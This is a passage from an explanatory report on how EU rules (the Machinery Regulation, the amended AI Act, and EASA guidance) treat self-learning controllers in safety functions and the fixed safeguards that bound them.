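The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including industrial robots, but excludes aircraft and most road vehicles. It requires an independent body to assess the conformity of safety components that perform a safety function by machine learning and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", and of machines with such systems built in. A safety function carries out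 a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists both categories among six higher-risk ones with compulsory third-party assessment.

Even with independent assessment, the Machinery Regulation limits what a safety component may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, which must also cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The regulation forbids the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this ban explicitly includes the learning phase.

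Suppose a fixed filter keeps |x| below 0.5 in the one-dimensional plant, whatever the learner does. The learner may then change its gain from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4, because the filter prevents the change from creating a hazard. If the filter itself learns from measurements and extends its limit from 0.5 to 0.68, as in the Gaussian process example, the machine has changed a safety setting. The manufacturer would then have to show that the procedure never extends the limit too far. The proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues is the right kind of argument, but its assumptions would also have to hold on the machine.

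The backups in the SeC-Learning Machine and Real-DRL are harder to classify. They recalculate their own gains while the robot runs, but they do this by solving equations rather than by machine learning. Read literally, the two machine-learning categories would not cover them, but the ban on hazardous changes still would.

Further duties apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour, whether or not the learning part performs a safety function. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data available for a year. A log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover five years. The log requirement suits a controller that engineers update at intervals better than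 one that updates itself continuously.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The obvious meaning is a system that keeps learning in use, but Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term also covers models that stopped learning before sale, because training is itself a form of evolution and the resulting behaviour is hard to predict. On this reading, most machine learning in safety functions would need independent assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, and the wording supports the narrower reading at least as well.

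The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain new protective measures. Learning within a range the manufacturer planned should not meet this definition, but learning that leads to an unforeseen hazard might, even if no person changed the machine.

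### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses continued learning more directly. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system may keep learning after sale without a new conformity assessment if the provider specified the changes at the first one. This amounts to approving a learner together with the range of policies it may reach. Article 15 also requires providers to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

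Most of the Act, however, no longer applies directly to machinery. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, after a vote on 16 June recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery moves out of the Act's full regime for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

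The provisions that the Commission must carry over include Article 15 but not Article 43, so the explicit permission for changes specified in advance may not extend to machinery. Manufacturers would then have to rely on the definition of a substantial modification. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, stresses that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. Until there are, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

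The amendments also make it easier to keep a learner separate from the safety function. Under the new Article 6, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system used solely for performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A controller that only saves energy in an office building would probably fall outside the definition. For a chemical plant, the answer may depend on the surrounding equipment. If independent safety instrumentation can always stop the process in time, a failure of the learner alone may endanger nobody, so a fixed safeguard of this kind can change the learner's legal status as well as the physical risk. But calling the learner an optimiser would not exempt it if its mistakes could harm people before anything stopped them.

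### Aviation

Under the 2026 amendments, approval of aircraft systems stays with the existing aviation authorities, but the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes further aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02) for companies preparing applications. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2), and leaves "advanced automation" (Level 3) to a later document. A learner that flew an aircraft by itself would probably be Level 3.

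The paper is, by its own description, a first set of objectives for a limited range of techniques, not definitive guidance. It therefore does not approve a learning controller or a fixed safeguard around one. An applicant must still agree with the agency on how to show that a particular system is safe.

### Keeping the safeguard valid

Even a safeguard that does not learn needs maintenance. During the commercial cooling trials, heat exchangers lost efficiency as dirt built up, then recovered suddenly after cleaning. Temperature sensors drifted, and recalibration made their readings jump. When readings shift, a limit that was correct can become too loose or too tight.

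People also relaxed BCOOLER's limits where they had proved too strict. On machinery under the new regulation, the ban on hazardous modifications would cover such changes by operators as well as changes by the learner. An approval that allows the policy to change freely therefore needs a procedure for changing the safeguard, and someone responsible for rechecking the safeguard whenever the sensors, the equipment or the limits change.
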